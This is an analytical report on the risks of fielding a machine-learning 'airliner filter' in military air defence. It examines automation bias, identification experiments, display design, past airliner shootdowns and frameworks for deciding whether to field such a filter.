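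Neither of those aircraft was an airliner, so a filter would have left both on the list. Operators may then treat a track's presence on the list as evidence that it is hostile. In the invented air picture, the nine remaining tracks are seven airliners, one friendly fighter with a broken transponder and one hostile aircraft, so an operator who assumed that all nine were hostile would be wrong about eight of them.

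The assumption becomes more tempting as the filter improves. A perfect filter would dismiss all 90 airliners and leave three aircraft, two of them hostile. The third is the friendly fighter, which is in the same position as the Tornado because its IFF reply is missing. If jamming stopped the filter from recognising one airliner, that airliner would be one of four tracks left on a list that operators have learned to associate with threats.

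Similar reasoning seems to have contributed to an accident in the Red Sea on the night of 21–22 December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. One missile destroyed a jet after its crew had ejected, and the other narrowly missed. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the US Navy's investigation, reports that observers aboard the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had landed. The two jets appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the crew mistook them for anti-ship missiles.

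The cruiser's IFF was faulty, and the data link that shared aircraft positions had repeatedly failed. A shift change had brought in operators who did not know about the IFF fault, according to The Washington Times (2025). Both faults therefore seemed to give them a reason to rule out friendly aircraft, mistakenly in each case. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training, weak backup aboard the cruiser and poor cohesion in the group as other causes.

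The accident suggests two precautions for airliner filters, although it did not involve one. The display should warn operators when a source the filter relies on has failed, and the warning should carry over to the next shift. The display should also show what the remaining tracks probably are. Operators are less likely to mistake the tracks for enemies if the display reads "Nine tracks, about seven of them probably airliners" than if it shows only nine bright symbols.

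### Patriot and Aegis compared

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argue that training and doctrine can build automation bias into an organisation. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), they compare the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis combat system. Both can identify tracks, recommend targets and fire without further human action, but the two services use them differently:

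| | Army, Patriot | Navy, Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred use | 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default | Several qualified sailors help identify a track, even when the system could do so itself |
| Training | Critics found too many rote drills and too little judgement | Manuals stress the sailors' responsibility and warn that equipment can fail |
| Accident | The 2003 shootdowns, in which crews trusted wrong classifications | The 1988 shootdown of Iran Air flight 655, in which the crew misread correct information |

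The comparison is consistent with the argument but is weak evidence for it. Three shootdowns are too few to reveal a difference between the services, especially without a count of how often each service identified aircraft correctly. The circumstances also differed in ways unrelated to doctrine. The Patriot crews were expecting ballistic missiles, which leave very little time to respond, and one battery was cut off from the wider air picture. The crew in 1988 was fighting Iranian vessels at the same time.

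The Navy's training material does not clearly favour human judgement either. A 1991 manual that Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita quote warns that IFF may be malfunctioning and advises sending aircraft to investigate. But if time is short and no correct reply arrives, it tells sailors to assume that the contact is an enemy. A sailor who followed this advice would distrust the equipment but still draw a dangerous conclusion from a missing reply.

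The Gettysburg accident, a month after their study appeared, weakens the contrast. An Aegis crew wrongly believed that its IFF and data link were working, which is much closer to the Army's supposed bias than to the Navy's. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the cruiser had operated with its group on only seven of the previous 45 days. Navy doctrine did not encourage scepticism that night, though it may still have done so in general.

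Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) instead attributes such accidents more to how militaries buy and develop software than to their culture. One of his examples is an earlier Patriot failure, in which the system tracked incoming missiles less precisely after running continuously for a long time. Specialists knew of the fault and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long. The Gettysburg investigation partly supports Ding, since officers told TWZ that the software problem affecting IFF extended well beyond cruisers.

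Patriot's own history provides better evidence for the role of training. Hawley recalls that when the Army introduced the system in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army came to rely on that mode while reducing its crews' training and experience. The system's missions and software also changed, so the effect of training can't be isolated. But the British board and the Defense Science Board both criticised how crews had learned to trust the system after examining the 2003 accidents. Their findings support the conclusion about training more directly than the comparison with Aegis does.

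### Experiments with aircraft identification

Experiments can separate the effect of a machine's advice from everything else that happens in a war. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, in a 2022 survey. Participants used the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's.

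After five practice rounds, each person classified ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and part of the image obscured. They gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. The advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and the researchers described this source as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong. These variations made eight conditions, and in a ninth people received no advice.

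Participants' reliance on the advice varied with their background in AI, in a pattern resembling the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are overconfident. Across the whole sample, participants were significantly more likely to change their answers when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested.

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey:

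| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Changed their answer after advice of any kind | 23% | 14% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of the easier trials with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following wrong AI advice when they received it | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice, as a share of the same easier trials | 45.1% | 44.4% |

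On either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while the matched members of the public hardly responded to this difference. The researchers see the results as evidence that military education helps people judge when to trust AI.

The figures for correct advice are probably not strong evidence of distrust. The cadets completed 2,360 trials, of which half were easier ones and 44 per cent included AI advice, so about 519 easier trials would have included advice. The percentages are based on 516 trials, so they appear to include nearly all of these, even those where the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was already right and kept that answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

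The public sample is also a poor stand-in for operators. Its 52 per cent accuracy is barely better than guessing between two answers, and people who cannot do a task have good reason to take advice. The cadets are closer to the intended users, but they are students rather than experienced air-defence crews, and their only reward was a tiny course bonus. The adviser was wrong about half the time, far more often than any usable filter would be.

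Both experiments measured only errors of commission. Participants examined each aircraft before the machine gave its answer, whereas a filter may dismiss a track before anyone has looked at it. The results therefore apply best to an operator reviewing a dismissal. They do not show how often operators would fail to look at a dismissed track at all.

*Eyes on the Mission* (2026) describes a more realistic test of a different kind of help. In a simulated military command centre, software tracked where mission commanders were looking and directed their attention to information they needed. The cues improved their performance and made their visual search more efficient. A similar aid could point out an unidentified track that an operator had neglected, without first declaring any other track safe.

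### Ways to show a dismissal

The display affects whether operators will notice a wrong dismissal and how much work they save:

| Display | Advantage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the track | Least clutter | Nobody can notice an error, and controllers lose sight of a real airliner |
| Dim the symbol | Less clutter, with the position still visible | Operators may learn to ignore dim symbols |
| Show a probability | The least certain dismissals stand out | A badly calibrated number gives false assurance |
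| Give a reason | Operators can compare it with other evidence | Reading it takes time, and a plausible reason may hide an error |

Aegis already has a setting called Drop-Track that removes tracks from the display if they match criteria for false tracks, such as those caused by weather clutter. Hiding a track thought to be an airliner is riskier, because a real aircraft is almost certainly there.

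The closest evidence for dimming comes from *FocusAdapt*, which tested partial removal. Partial removal reduced mental effort and working time, but increased the share of time spent on relevant objects in only one subtask, compared with four when there was little clutter. Participants wanted to control what the software removed and to keep some objects that were irrelevant to the task. Dimming therefore looks like a reasonable compromise, though operators need a way to restore a track to full brightness.

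The cadet experiment indirectly supports showing operators probabilities, because cadets gave more weight to a better-tested adviser. But the researchers described the adviser's general reliability and did not give a probability for each aircraft. The probabilities a filter needs are also hard to tell apart. 99.9 and 99.99 per cent look almost the same, although the first means ten times as many errors. Giving the chance of error as "one in 1,000" or "one in 10,000" would make the difference clearer.

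The reasons a system gives for an identification help only if operators can check them. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a review by Romeo and Conti, who found that the best protection against automation bias is to make people verify the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. An operator can check both facts in "broadcast position 350 metres from the radar position, flight plan matches", whereas "flies like an airliner" only repeats the filter's conclusion.

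*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) proposes a way to limit how much controllers have to read. They would normally see only planned flight paths, proposed instructions and conflict warnings, and could ask for the reasoning behind any decision. The designers have built prototypes but have not yet tested them with controllers. An airliner filter could likewise dim the tracks it dismisses and show its reasons on request. It would still need to flag doubtful dismissals, since a complacent operator is unlikely to ask about them.

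### Loss of skill

Operators who rarely identify aircraft themselves may become worse at it. Hawley warns that people removed from direct control take longer to notice and respond to problems, and can gradually lose basic skills. Airline pilots who rely heavily on automatic flight controls have the same difficulty. Hawley bases this warning on earlier research and his experience with Patriot, and gives no measurement of how quickly air-defence crews lose their skills.

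In the invented air picture, the filter would cut an operator's practice from 93 identifications to 9. Most of the lost practice would be on ordinary airliners, which teach operators what normal traffic looks like. If jamming then put dozens of airliners back on the list at once, the crew would have to identify them by hand, with less practice behind them and probably less time.

Simulators can replace some of this practice, but Hawley points out that they are least convincing in the extreme situations where a person most needs to intervene. After 2003, the Army taught Patriot crews to question the system's classifications and added incidents like the shootdowns to their training. But it did not make the training much longer, and operators still moved to other posts before they became truly proficient. In later software tests, crews kept making similar errors when events departed from the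 script.

Crews could stay in practice by working some shifts with the filter off when traffic is light. Checking a random sample of dismissed tracks would also give them practice, and it helps to measure the filter's error rate. Operators should record their own answers before they see the filter's, because automation bias could otherwise lead them to accept its answer without properly assessing the track.

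## What past shootdowns show about the value of a filter

Air defences have shot down several airliners. Four of these shootdowns, between 1988 and 2024, killed 802 people in all, and investigators' findings on them help to show what a filter could have changed. In each case civil controllers knew what the aircraft was, but a filter would have helped only if it had got that information to the crew who fired, in time and in a form they believed.

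Johnson, Green and colleagues, in *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain*, divide the sequence from first detection to the end of an attack into 28 functions. An airliner filter helps with a few of them, mainly "classify", "identify" and "sort". Others, such as passing on information about a target, verifying the rules of engagement and issuing the order, can fail even when the classification is correct.

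Four kinds of failure recur in the investigations. Classification fails when people or software have the evidence and draw the wrong conclusion. Connection fails when the evidence exists but does not reach the crew. Procedure fails when the crew skip or misapply a required step, such as asking permission. Command fails when those in charge let airliners keep flying near crews who expect an attack, or give a weapon to people who cannot see the wider air picture.

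No investigator tested a filter in any of these cases, so all statements below about what a filter would have done are judgements. The simple filter assumed here compares each radar track with civil transponder signals and flight plans, and a display shows the crew which tracks are probably airliners.

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus A300 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. About seven minutes later the ship's crew fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people aboard. Johnson and colleagues cite this as an example of a time-critical decision under stress.

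Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US Navy's investigation of its own crew, and ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, held a separate inquiry. Both found strong evidence that the aircraft was an airliner. It was climbing steadily inside its airway, and its transponder was sending a civil code. The flight was also in the airline timetable, though it had left 27 minutes late.

Most of this evidence was aboard the ship. The Aegis combat system's recordings show a climbing aircraft with a civil code, but crew members told the captain that it was descending towards them. One operator reported a military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, which also used Bandar Abbas. The Navy's investigators thought he had probably picked up a reply from another aircraft at the airfield. A sailor checked the timetable but overlooked the flight. The captain had three minutes and 40 seconds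 to decide after first hearing of the possible threat. An officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but the captain decided to fire.

US warships also failed to reach the aircraft by radio. They made 11 calls, seven of them on a military frequency that an airliner cannot receive. The other four, on the civil emergency frequency, got no answer. ICAO found that the warships had no equipment for listening to ordinary air traffic control frequencies, where they could have heard the crew talking to controllers.

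A filter would probably have helped more here than in any of the other three cases. It could have kept the civil code attached to the right track, read the altitude trend correctly and searched the timetable without overlooking a line. It would have needed a generous timing tolerance, because a 15-minute limit would have rejected a flight that was 27 minutes late.

A filter might not have prevented the 1988 shootdown, for two reasons. First, ADS-B did not exist then, and a fighter can carry a civil transponder too, so a cautious filter might have kept any aircraft from an airfield shared with the military on the list of possible threats. Second, one of the captain's officers had already given him the right answer, and he did not act on it. A label on the display would have been harder to overlook than a spoken remark, but he might have discounted it too.

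### Malaysia Airlines 17

On 17 July 2014, a missile destroyed a Boeing 777 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people aboard. The aircraft was about as easy to recognise as an airliner can be. It was cruising at 33,000 feet on an established airway, its transponder was working, and it was in contact with Ukrainian controllers. Public flight-tracking websites showed its position.

The Dutch Safety Board concluded in 2015 that a warhead from a Buk, a Soviet-designed surface-to-air missile system, had exploded beside the cockpit. The Joint Investigation Team, a criminal inquiry by five countries, traced the launcher to a Russian army brigade and the launch site to farmland held by Russian-backed separatists. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence. Russia denies involvement.

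Nobody has established publicly what the launcher's crew saw. A Buk battery normally has a separate search radar and a command vehicle, but a launcher can work alone using its own radar, which has a much narrower view. The inquiry found evidence of a single launcher. Separatist forces had been shooting down Ukrainian military aircraft for weeks, and the court accepted that the crew may have mistaken the airliner for one.

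The airliner was covering about 15 kilometres a minute, so a crew relying on one launcher's radar would probably have had only a few minutes. That would have been plenty of time for a filter to work. A cheap ADS-B receiver would have picked up the airliner's broadcast, which matched its motion.

A filter would probably not have changed the outcome, even though the classification was easy, because it is unlikely that anyone would have installed one. Whoever sent a launcher across a border without its search radar was not preparing it to operate safely among civil traffic. Keeping airliners away was the stronger safeguard. Ukraine had closed the airspace only below 32,000 feet, and 160 airliners flew over the area that day before it closed the rest. The Safety Board concluded that Ukraine had sufficient reason beforehand to close it completely.

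### Ukraine International Airlines 752

On 8 January 2020, Iranian air defences were expecting retaliation for the ballistic missiles Iran had fired a few hours earlier at bases used by US forces in Iraq. A Boeing 737 took off from Tehran's main airport for Kyiv. Within about three minutes, a mobile air-defence unit of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps fired the first of two missiles at it, and all 176 people aboard were killed.

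Iran's accident investigators published their final report in March 2021. They describe a chain of errors:

1. After moving the unit, its crew did not realign the radar with north, which left its directions wrong by about 107 degrees.
2. An operator saw the departing airliner as a target coming from a different direction, and classified it as a threat.
3. He tried to report it, but the message did not reach the coordination centre.
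4. He fired without the permission that the rules required.

Less than a minute passed from detection to launch. Military coordinators elsewhere in the same organisation knew the aircraft was a civil flight, because they had to approve civil departures that morning and had approved this one.

The investigators worked for Iran, whose forces shot down the aircraft, and Canada and Ukraine criticised their report for leaving out senior officials. A Canadian forensic team found no evidence that anyone had planned the attack, but held the Iranian authorities responsible for keeping the airspace open and for how they ran their defences. The radar error and the missing message are therefore probably only part of the explanation.

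A filter at the unit might have made matters worse. An error of 107 degrees moves a track by about 1.6 times its distance from the radar, so an aircraft ten kilometres away would have appeared 16 kilometres from its true position. The filter would have searched for a broadcast near the false position, found none, and counted that as evidence against the track being an airliner. This would have given a crew already expecting cruise missiles another reason to fire.

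A better-designed filter could have noticed that one broadcasting aircraft matched the radar track in distance, height and speed and differed only in direction, which is a recognisable sign of a misaligned radar. Checking the alignment against several earlier departures would have been safer still, because it would not have depended on the last 60 seconds. With such a check, a filter might well have prevented the shootdown. A filter at the coordination centre, which had the track's true position, would have correctly dismissed the airliner as a threat, but this would have made no difference because the link to the unit had failed.

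### Azerbaijan Airlines 8243

The least complete of the four investigations concerns an Embraer 190 flying from Baku to Grozny, in southern Russia, on 25 December 2024. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025), the preliminary report from Kazakhstan's transport ministry found that external objects struck the aircraft twice in quick succession at 05:13 UTC, when it was about to land. The crew flew on across the Caspian Sea, but the aircraft crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people aboard.

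Investigators found holes in the tail, left wing and left engine, some of them distinctly rectangular, according to Fergana. In an interim statement a year after the crash, the ministry said a warhead had "presumably" caused the damage (TRT World, *Kazakhstan interim report cites possible warhead impact in AZAL plane crash*). Fragments of an iron-based alloy had pierced a pipe in one of the hydraulic systems (Report.az, *Interim report says AZAL plane was shot down over Grozny*). Forensic tests found no traces of explosive on the metal objects, and investigators had not established where the warhead came from (The Astana Times, *AZAL Crash Near Aktau*).

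Report.az's headline therefore goes further than the interim findings. The political record is clearer. President Vladimir Putin said in October 2025 that two Russian missiles had exploded near the aircraft while air defences were engaging Ukrainian drones. Петрова (2026) reports in *Россия и Азербайджан договорились о компенсациях за крушение самолета AZAL* that the Russian and Azerbaijani foreign ministries announced a settlement in April 2026 that includes compensation. By June, Вести.UZ's *Москва и Баку закрыли тему крушения самолёта AZAL* (2026) was attributing the crash to the accidental triggering of an air-defence system.

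"Accidental" could mean two things. If a launcher fired without anyone intending it to, there was no decision for a filter to influence. If a crew deliberately fired at what they took for a drone and hit an airliner, identification was central. Publishing the crew's display recordings, orders and launch times would show which happened, but the settlement leaves both governments with less reason to press for their release. Azerbaijan had earlier demanded a full investigation of air-defence activity in the area. Kazakhstan had not yet issued its final report at the time of the interim statement.

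Even if a crew did make an identification error, a filter based on broadcasts would have been weak around Grozny, where the tracking service Flightradar24 reported strong satellite-navigation interference. Controllers were in contact with the flight, and a jet 36 metres long usually has a much larger radar echo than an attack drone, so physical evidence might have worked better. We cannot conclude much more about this case until someone publishes what the crew saw.

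### Where the evidence stopped

| Flight | Evidence that it was an airliner | Evidence that reached the crew who fired | Time to decide | Cause found | Likely effect of a filter (judgement) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | Civil code, airway, steady climb, timetable | Nearly all of it, but they misread or missed it | 3 minutes 40 seconds | Crew took it for an attacking fighter | Probably helpful, if the captain had trusted it |
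| Malaysia Airlines 17 | Civil code, flight plan, contact with controllers, high cruise | Not established | Not established, probably a few minutes | Buk missile fired from separatist-held land | Little, because nobody was likely to install one |
| Ukraine International 752 | Approved departure, civil code, normal climb | A track in the wrong direction, and no reply from the centre | Under a minute | Misaligned radar, lost message, firing without permission | Harmful with simple matching, possibly decisive with an alignment check |
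| Azerbaijan Airlines 8243 | Flight plan, contact with controllers, size | Not published | Not published | Presumably a warhead, origin not established in the interim findings | Unknown, and small if it relied on broadcasts |

Only in the first case is there good evidence that the crew had most of the information they needed and drew the wrong conclusion. The shootdown over Tehran resulted mainly from failures of connection and procedure, beginning with a radar that nobody had set up properly. Over Ukraine, the failures investigators could document were failures of command. A more accurate classifier would have addressed only a small part of these problems.

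A filter's value also depends on whether its output reaches the crew and whether they act on it, as an invented example shows. Suppose a filter recognises 98 per cent of the airliners that a crew would otherwise fire at. Its output reaches the crew half the time, and when it does, they act on it 70 per cent of the time. The filter then saves about 34 airliners in 100. Raising recognition to 99.9 per cent would increase that to about 35, while getting the output to the crew 90 per cent of the time would increase it to about 62.

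Even 98 per cent is a generous estimate for aircraft like those in the table. One was late, another appeared in the wrong place and a third was flying through jamming. A recognition rate measured on routine traffic would overstate how well a filter recognises the flights most likely to be shot at.

The cases also give little support to the main argument for a filter, that it frees crews from checking airliners. None of the published findings attributes a shootdown to a crew having too many airliners to identify. The crew of the Vincennes were overloaded, but largely by a surface battle. A warning that a particular track was probably an airliner might have saved these flights, and a filter that only dismisses airliner tracks does not give one. A designer who wants the filter to protect airliners has to show that warning to the person who can fire, and make it work when the network is down.

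Four losses are also not enough to estimate the probability that a crew will fire on an airliner because it is still unidentified. Without that probability, the dismissal rule cannot account for that risk. Airlines operate tens of millions of flights each year, but nobody counts how many pass unidentified within range of a crew ready to shoot. Records of near misses would help, but militaries rarely publish them.

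### Shots at Borris and a near-firing in Lithuania

On the evening of 28 September 2025, Danish soldiers at the Borris firing range in western Jutland fired 43 shots at what they believed were drones. A turboprop airliner operated by the Norwegian carrier Widerøe was passing at the time on its way to Billund. Some witnesses believe the soldiers fired at the airliner, but the military denies it.

The military has changed its account of when the soldiers fired. A report in November 2025 put the shots at 20:20, more than ten minutes after the aircraft had gone. Then the broadcaster TV 2 found a text message that a local resident had sent at 20:09: "They just shot at a plane over the Borris camp" (sUAS News, *‘They just shot at a plane’*, 2026). On 1 October 2026 the army chief, Major General Peter Boysen, conceded that the soldiers had fired between 20:06 and 20:08, while the airliner was passing.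 He maintained that they had not fired in its direction (Grimnes, *Dansk hærsjef innrømmer*, 2026).

B.T.'s *Forsvaret erkender forkert tidslinje i sag om skud ved passagerfly* (2026) reports the basis for the new time. A soldier recorded a video at 20:06 and thought the shooting began just afterwards, and the military places a phone call made at 20:07:57 after the shots. The army had already made this estimate before the November 2025 report, and the new report does not explain why the earlier one gave the time as 20:20.

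The military's best argument is that the airliner was out of range. It says the aircraft flew at 2,100 metres and never came closer than about 2,700 metres to the soldiers, whose ammunition could reach about 1,900 metres at most. sUAS News gives the height as 2,800 metres, which does not fit a closest distance of 2,700, but either height is above the stated limit, so the soldiers probably could not have hit the aircraft. They may still have been aiming at it, because people can shoot at lights in the dark that are farther away than they think. The claim remains unproven, and the corrected time removes the strongest evidence against it.

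A filter could have helped under either version, provided its output reached the soldiers with guns in the field. It could have identified the lights as an airliner if they mistook it for a drone, or signalled them to wait two minutes if they were firing at real drones. Neither requires machine learning, and a phone showing ADS-B traffic might have been enough. In both versions, the problem seems to be that flight information did not reach the soldiers, and perhaps that procedures failed too.

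The aircraft in the Lithuanian case was an ultralight, a very small light aircraft. In November 2026 the country's chief of defence, General Raimundas Vaikšnoras, disclosed that a fighter had come close to firing at it in the spring. Daily Baltic's *Vaikšnoras says fighter nearly fired at an ultralight aircraft* (2026) reports that forces were almost ready to fire when they identified it. Vaikšnoras also said there had been several such incidents that were not widely discussed. *Fighter Nearly Fired on Light Plane, General Says* (Teige, 2026) notes that the published excerpts of the interview give neither a date nor a place.

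An airliner filter would almost certainly not have helped. An ultralight is slow and low, has a small radar echo and may carry no transponder, so even a perfect filter would have left it on the list. It would have stood out more with the airliners removed, which might have led to an earlier check or made it look more like a drone.

The safeguard that seems to have worked was a peacetime rule that Lithuanian forces must identify a target visually before destroying it, since it could be a person in a balloon or on a paraglider. Visual identification takes time and depends on the weather, and the pilot of the Gripen over Poland could not meet such a requirement. After the incident, the military also improved its procedures with Oro navigacija, the civil air navigation service, for quickly closing specific areas of airspace. This addresses connection and command, and it protects light aircraft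 that a filter cannot recognise.

### Fighters lost to friendly fire in 2026

The war with Iran has added several cases that involved no airliner. Friendly forces shot down three US F-15s in its first weeks, according to Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* attributes the friendly fire to Kuwait. It also reports that the pilot of one of those jets was shot down again about a month later, by a surface-to-air missile over Iran. This second loss can confuse counts, but it was due to enemy fire, so the number lost to friendly fire remains three.

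On 4 December 2026 a US F-16 went down near the coast of Oman after drone and missile attacks on shipping and US forces. The pilot ejected and was recovered. Slayton quotes US Central Command's preliminary assessment, which attributes the ejection to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". It is not clear whether anything hit the F-16, and the investigation continues.

An airliner filter would not directly address any of these errors. If it worked correctly, it would label an F-15 or an F-16 "not an airliner" and leave it on the list for someone to identify. Removing airliners from the list might have given the crews more time, but nothing published about these losses suggests that civil traffic had distracted them.

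These crews needed to know whose aircraft they were looking at. IFF, flight plans shared between allies and a working data link all help establish this, as the Tornado loss of 2003 had already shown. Recognising the exact type could also help, because Iran flies neither the F-15 nor the F-16. To do this reliably, a classifier would have to learn to recognise fighters from many angles, including types that rarely appear in public data, and the crew would still have to receive its answer before they fired.

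## Deciding whether such a filter should be fielded

In December 2018, in response to a question from the US Navy, analysts at CNA, a non-profit research organisation that works for the Navy, said that AI could help with combat identification in air and missile defence, and gave an airliner filter as their example. *An AI Framework for the Department of the Navy* (Lewis and Vavrichek, 2019) describes the filter as a simple use of AI that would thin out the air picture and save limited identification resources for aircraft still unidentified, but gives no error rates for it.

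The 2018 report *Combat Identification: An Opportunity for Using AI in Warfighting*, by Lewis, Matheny, Lauer and Perry, also set out a general way to choose between possible uses of AI. CNA's two-page summary, *A Strategic Framework for Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, groups the criteria under two questions. "Can I?" covers whether current AI can do the task and whether there are enough unbiased data. "Should I?" covers whether the application serves the most urgent operational plans, fills a gap in capability, answers a competitor's advances, or lowers costs and frees scarce resources.

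For an airliner filter, "Can I?" is easier to answer for airliners than for other aircraft, because public recordings contain plenty of airliners but few fighters and almost no aircraft imitating airliners.

The best argument for fielding such a filter is that it might free scarce resources, but nobody seems to have published how much of a crew's time goes on identifying airliners. That share limits the benefit. A filter that dismisses nine airliners in ten would save at most 9 per cent of operators' time if they spend 10 per cent of it identifying airliners, and at most 54 per cent if they spend 60 per cent. A navy could measure the share by timing its own operators for a few weeks before buying a filter.

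CNA designed its questions to ration investment because it feared that the military would spread money too thinly across every promising use of AI. It recommended several short pilot projects because any one of them might fail. The questions therefore help to decide whether a filter is worth developing, but not whether a particular ship should use it at a given time, although CNA separately lists conditions for success, such as suitable test methods and training that gives operators appropriate trust.

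### Scope, data and operators

*AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) gives commanders three things to examine when deciding whether to use an AI system: its scope, its data, and how people and the software work together. It covers operational-level decisions, such as coordinating several units, and expressly excludes tools for selecting tactical targets and for situational awareness in peacetime. An airliner filter is close to both excluded categories, so applying the framework to it goes beyond what the framework was written for. The paper's warnings about unfamiliar conditions apply well to such a filter, but its advice on chatbots and on forecasting political unrest does not.

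A system's scope is the set of uses and conditions for which its developers have built and tested it. Probasco and colleagues point out that models of shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020 when the pandemic changed people's habits. They also doubt that a model trained to find flooded buildings in pictures of Houston would work well in Russia or Germany. An airliner filter trained on one region's peacetime traffic could also fail in another region or in wartime.

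They also separate predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people. An airliner's position in 30 seconds depends largely on physics, but nobody can calculate what a co-pilot will decide to do. The filter's written scope should therefore state that the filter estimates an aircraft's type and gives no assurance about intent. More data would improve the estimate of type but would not remove the uncertainty about intent.

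Probasco and colleagues warn that one busy sensor can dominate the data and that adversaries hide their most valuable capabilities. They also treat the operator and the software as a single system, so a classifier's score on recorded tracks is only part of the evidence needed to decide whether to field it.

They also warn that organisations may come to expect commanders to "do more with less" because the software seems easy to use. If a navy removed two operators from each watch because the filter did their work, the remaining crew might not manage when the filter failed.

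### What other frameworks add

In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) divide decisions into prediction and judgement. Prediction means using available data to fill in missing information, such as an aircraft's type. Judgement means deciding which outcomes matter and how much. They argue that good data and sound judgement become more valuable as AI makes prediction easier.

They favour automation where the data are good and the judgement is clear, and human-machine teams where the data are good but the judgement is difficult. Organisations are tempted to automate too early when the data are poor but the judgement seems clear. An airliner filter can move from good data to poor data in one night. It has good data on routine traffic in quiet periods, but heavy jamming during an attack makes the data worse just as the instruction to ignore airliners seems most obviously right.

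In a study of command and control for the US Air Force, RAND set out a method that starts with describing the problem before choosing the software. The description covers how fast events move, how noisy and incomplete the information is, and how clear the goals are. The next step is to check whether an AI system has the capabilities the problem demands, such as robustness or explainability. By that standard, a neural network that scores slightly higher without jamming may be a worse choice than a method whose accuracy falls only gradually under jamming.

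*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Methods for Use in Kill Chain Functions* (Burns and Collier, 2021), from the US Naval Postgraduate School, develops evaluation criteria for the separate steps of a naval engagement and uses them to match AI methods to steps. Finding that a classifier suits the "classify" step does not establish that it suits the step at which someone decides to fire.

| Framework | What it asks that the others largely leave out | Consequence for an airliner filter |
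|---|---|---|
| CNA | Is this problem worth the money? | Measure the time that airliners take up |
| Probasco and colleagues | Do today's conditions still match the tests, and is the unit ready? | Authorise use by place and time, and withdraw it when conditions change |
| Goldfarb and Lindsay | Who decides what each error is worth? | A commander, rather than a programmer, sets the threshold |
| RAND | What kind of problem is it, before anyone picks a method? | Prefer robustness to a slightly higher score |
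| Burns and Collier | Which exact step does the method serve? | Test again before using the output at another step |

None of these questions directly compares the filter with what a crew could do without machine learning. In a study of how the Air Force should test AI, the US National Academies note that users will compare a system's performance with AI to its performance before AI was added. For an airliner filter, a suitable comparison is a fixed rule that matches each track with a broadcast and a flight plan.

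### Three designs and a flight-plan rule

Developers could build the filter to rank tracks, dismiss them, or serve as a firing aid that shows its result to the person deciding whether to shoot.

Take the invented air picture of 90 airliners and ten other aircraft. At the same rates as before, the flight-plan rule matches 95 per cent of airliners and 1 per cent of other aircraft, so it deals with about 85 airliners with no machine learning at all. The question is what the motion classifier, which accepts 90 per cent of airliners and 10 per cent of others, can do with the rest. These are averages over many such pictures:

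| | Normal broadcasts | Half the broadcasts jammed |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks without a match | 4.5 airliners, 9.9 others | 47.2 airliners, 9.9 others |
| Of these, accepted by the classifier | 4.0 airliners, 1.0 other | 42.5 airliners, 1.0 other |
| Of these, rejected by the classifier | 0.5 airliners, 8.9 others | 4.7 airliners, 8.9 others |

#### Ranking

The classifier is useful for ranking tracks during jamming, when the rule alone leaves 57 in no particular order. An operator who starts with the tracks the classifier did not accept as airliners finds nine of the ten other aircraft among the first 14. On a normal day the gain is small, because the rule leaves only about 14 tracks.

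#### Dismissing

The same classifier is much less suitable for dismissing tracks that the rule did not match. Of the unmatched tracks it accepts as airliners, one in five is something else on a normal day, and one in 44 under jamming. Both rates are far above the threshold of one in 10,000 calculated earlier from example costs.

A filter that dismisses tracks can make better use of the classifier as a veto. If the filter dismisses a track only when the rule and the classifier agree, the operator has eight or nine more airliners to check in each picture, but wrong dismissals fall from one in ten pictures to one in 100. This assumes that the two tests fail independently, which would not hold for military transports on ordinary routes.

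#### Advising on whether to fire

A firing aid can give a crew a reason to fire or, with the message "probably an airliner", a reason to hold fire. Under jamming, the classifier could give that airliner warning for about 42 of the 47 airliners that have no match. The warning would be wrong about one time in 44. That is far too often for the crew to dismiss a track on the warning alone, but the warning is reliable enough to justify another 20 seconds of checking if the crew has the time.

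It is dangerous to shoot at a track because it was not recognised as an airliner. If IFF has already cleared the seven friendly fighters whose transponders work, about seven of the remaining tracks fail both the flight-plan rule and the classifier under jamming, and nearly five of those are airliners. A crew that took failure on two separate tests as confirmation that a track was hostile would be wrong most of the time.

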